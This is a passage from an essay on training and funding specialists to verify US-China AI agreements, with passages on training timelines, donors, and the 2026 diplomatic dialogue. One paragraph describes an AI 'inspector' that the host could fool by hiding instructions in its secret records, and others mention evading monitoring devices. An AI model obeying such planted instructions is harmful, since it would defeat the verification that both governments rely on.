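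Universities could give these specialists a home in an ordinary department, which physicists in arms control lacked. Computer scientists can publish work on verification in their field's usual venues. Cankaya and colleagues presented their network taps at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in 2026. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) appeared there too, at the second workshop on technical AI governance. A young researcher with papers like these can apply for a normal post in computer science, or leave for a company.

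That second paper discusses agreements that would forbid certain research, including research that threatens the verification system. Such a treaty would need an exemption for students, because people learn to build good seals by breaking bad ones.

To create permanent posts, a funder could repeat MacArthur's 2003 offer, which required the university to keep the post after the grant ran out. Those grants ranged from $950,000 to $2.1 million, or about $1.6 million to $3.6 million in 2024 prices. Five such grants would cost between $8 million and $18 million. MacArthur sometimes ended up paying for existing staff, so the contract should explicitly require a new post whose holder works on verification.

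Governments also need specialists close to their diplomats. CAISI could supply some, and the Institute for Progress wants it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. Keeping these specialists is harder, because a CAISI engineer with offers from AI companies may leave after two years. James Timbie was valuable because he stayed for 44 years.

### How long it would take to train 200 people

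Suppose a funder wants 200 new specialists, four times the present number. Harvard's arms-control centre averaged 16 research fellows a year. One centre of that size would need 12.5 years to take in 200 people, and five centres would need 2.5 years.

Those figures assume that everyone stays in the field, which is too optimistic. Of the students whom the Berkeley nuclear consortium supported, 48% took jobs in nuclear security. If the same share of AI fellows stayed, a funder would have to train about 417 people to get 200. Some of those who stayed at first would also leave later. With a intake of specialists each year *a* and a share *r* of them leaving annually, the number after *t* years is

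N = a × (1 − (1 − r)ᵗ) ÷ r

The last column below assumes that 10% leave each year, which is a guess.

| Centres with 16 fellows a year | Years to 200 if all stay | If 48% stay | If 48% stay and 10% of them leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 26 | Never (levels off at about 77) |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Five centres with a combined 80 fellows a year would cost $20 million annually, assuming $250,000 per fellow including supervision and overheads. That is almost three times what private donors offered in 2024 and 2025, but less than a fifth of Vela's first-year budget.

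Finding supervisors may be harder than finding the money. If each experienced researcher can supervise two newcomers, 80 fellows need 40 supervisors, which is most of the people now in the field. Few would be left to build the prototypes. The centres would have to start small and grow as their first fellows became able to teach, so the times in the table are the shortest possible.

The table also counts people when they enter training. A doctorate takes about five years, so students who started in 2027 would finish around 2032, no matter how many centres there were. A government that wanted an agreement sooner would have to retrain engineers and cryptographers. An experienced chip designer or data-centre engineer already has the skills that take longest to learn. They lack mostly what physicists new to arms control lacked, including the habit of thinking about how an opponent might cheat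 and an understanding of how a treaty's wording determines what counts as a violation. A one-year fellowship could probably teach them enough of this to be useful on a team.

Retraining would not be enough for every task. Nobody yet knows how to prove an entire training run in zero knowledge with a reasonable amount of computation, or how to be sure that a rival's chip contains no sabotage. These problems need research by doctoral students and their professors. It would probably be sensible to start the retraining and doctoral programs at the same time, and to give the first fellowships mainly to experienced engineers who could later supervise the students.

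### How far AI tools could do the work

AI systems may reduce the number of people needed. The Institute for Progress reports an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days and improved performance by 97%. Two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time. Models that can do this could also write the software for a network tap, search for patterns in power readings or suggest ways to cheat. This would help a small field that has not yet built working prototypes of most of its designs.

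Some researchers would go further and use AI as the inspector. Acting as an information barrier, a model that both sides trusted would read the host's secret records, report only whether the host had kept the agreement, and then lose its memory of the records. But the host controls the records and could hide instructions in them to fool the model. The Institute for Progress expects a constant contest between new tricks and new defences. Both governments would also have to agree on who trained the inspector.

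AI will probably shorten the engineering work a great deal but the diplomatic work very little, because AI tools are least useful where verification depends on trust between people. A Chinese delegation is unlikely to accept that an American device is safe because an American model has checked it. Someone the delegation knows has to take the device apart. Inspectors must also visit buildings, examine cables and notice when the host is nervous. AI also helps those trying to cheat, so verifiers may spend some of the time it saves countering more ingenious evasion.

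### Pay, company secrets and a few donors

The people with the most relevant experience work for AI and chip companies, which can pay far more than a university or a government agency, so competing on salary would use up the budget quickly. Borrowing people may work better. JASON's members kept their university jobs and spent six weeks each summer on government problems, and companies could lend engineers in the same way. If one in twenty signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* spent a year on verification, that would be 65 people, more than the whole field today. Even one in twenty may be too high, because signing a letter takes far less commitment than giving up a year.

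Engineers on loan from AI companies would know how fast a good team can run a large job. Outsiders cannot easily learn this because the companies publish much less than they used to. The Institute for Progress notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020, while outsiders today poorly understand how the companies' newer training methods drive progress. The engineers would still owe their employers secrecy, so they could probably teach general methods but not discuss the latest model.

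The consortium proposal creates a conflict of interest like the one at the weapons laboratories, because the companies that a treaty would restrict would help to choose the goals, donate the machines and lend the staff. They could steer the work towards checks that place little burden on them. Lucid's rule that an outside red team controls the tests is a good safeguard, and the consortium could adopt it for everything it funds.

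The small number of donors is just as serious a weakness. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, provided two-thirds of the 2024 money, and all of it went to firms. The universities got 94% of theirs from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. If either donor lost interest, as Ford and later MacArthur did in nuclear security, part of the field could disappear within a year or two. Government money would make the field more stable, though the abolition of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency shows that government support can end too.

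Independent review is also difficult in a field this small, because the same few people write the main studies, review each other's proposals and advise the funders. The Institute for Progress, for example, thanks Mauricio Baker, lead author of the RAND study, for commenting on its report. This is not improper, but a mistaken assumption could spread through the field before any outsider noticed. Nuclear verification, by contrast, had critics in several countries and on both sides of every treaty.

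### Counterparts in China

An agreement between the United States and China would need specialists on both sides, because neither government would accept equipment that only the other understood. None of the 2024 grants went to an institution in China. The Institute for Progress recommends that the network of national AI institutes, which has ten members including the United States, Britain and Singapore, work with China's institute on verification techniques. It accepts that American leadership of the research could make foreign governments trust the results less, but decided that speed mattered more.

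It is risky for American engineers to develop a system alone. If they finish in three years and Chinese engineers then need three more to check it, rushing has saved no time. Working together from the beginning would be slower at first, but both sides would know the equipment when negotiations began. The network experts from both blocs who prepared the test ban had that advantage.

Training Chinese specialists need not cost much, as MacArthur's small grant to Tsinghua University showed, but visas, export controls and suspicion of Chinese engineers would now get in the way. Choosing the right hardware could avoid part of the problem. Amodo's pilot runs on the H200, which the United States had approved for sale to China, so a Chinese team might be able to repeat the tests on its own machines. But Washington tightened chip restrictions again in November 2026, and Chinese companies also use their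 own chips, which would need separate tests.

### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed it again in 2026, but neither government has announced talks on verification. In September, AI came up during their economic and trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which it said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

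Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in charge of them. He did not mention limits on AI or ways to verify such limits.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This is the most specific promise from the talks, and the methods now under development would do little to verify it. A power meter can help show whether a cluster is training a model, but not whether an officer approved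 a strike. If governments care most about military promises, they may need specialists in weapons and command systems more than experts on data centres.

The Shenzhen meeting brought no major breakthrough. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says the Chinese side announced more cooperation on AI, days after Washington moved to further restrict China's access to chips. In a speech at the same summit, Trump said the United States would oppose any "globalist" regulation of AI, and officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

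Neither government appears to have said whether technical experts take part in the dialogue. An exchange of testing methods would be hard to hold without them. But the officials who speak about the dialogue are politicians, and on the American side the Treasury has done most of the talking. A young verification specialist who joined the State Department's arms-control staff might have no part in it.

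### Exchanging practice or testing together

Supporters of a modest dialogue have a good case. The two governments can compare testing methods and report accidents without agreeing on any limits, and each success makes the next step easier. Joint work on equipment would be much more sensitive. Engineers who help build a monitoring device learn how to defeat it, and the United States would be sharing knowledge of chips with China while trying to keep advanced chips from it. If talks on verification broke down in public, the governments might stop reporting accidents to each other. Because Trump opposes international regulation, the dialogue could also lose its support in Washington if it became more ambitious.

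Others want technical preparation to start before governments agree on what to limit. In Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security argues that the technology should be ready for whatever the two sides eventually decide. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress cites an X-ray scanner at Soviet missile factories, which measured the width of missiles without revealing other secrets. The scanner shows that a narrow measurement can satisfy both sides, but Fist's claim that it made the INF Treaty possible is too strong, since the two governments were still settling how to use their radiation detectors after they had signed.

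There is also an economic reason to hurry. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries that keep adding chips while the pause lasts. The more chips a country has, the faster a secret project can overtake the frozen state of the art, and the less time its rival has to respond. Keeping the agreement safe therefore takes more and more monitoring, and the agreement fails when the monitoring costs more than either country gains by cooperating. In the simulation, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 if both countries do matching safety research that the other can verify, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures are more precise than any forecast of AI could be, but the direction is plausible. Better and cheaper monitoring methods would make an agreement last longer, and somebody has to develop them before the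 pause begins.

The Institute for Progress takes a position between the two. It wants American and Chinese officials to start discussing which technologies they would use, and whether the two countries or a third party would do the audits, while each country develops its equipment at home. Developing equipment separately avoids sharing sensitive designs, but it gives the engineers little chance to learn why the other side distrusts their work.

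A small joint test could avoid most of these objections. The Group of Scientific Experts could start early because earthquake records revealed few secrets, and a test using an openly published AI model on older chips could also reveal little. American and Chinese engineers could run the model at one site, record its traffic and recompute a sample, then try to cheat each other's checks. They would learn what causes false alarms and get to know their counterparts. Singapore, which belongs to the network of national institutes, might be an acceptable host. The test would not cover the largest clusters or the newest chips, and a government that feared teaching its rival how to cheat could still refuse to take part.
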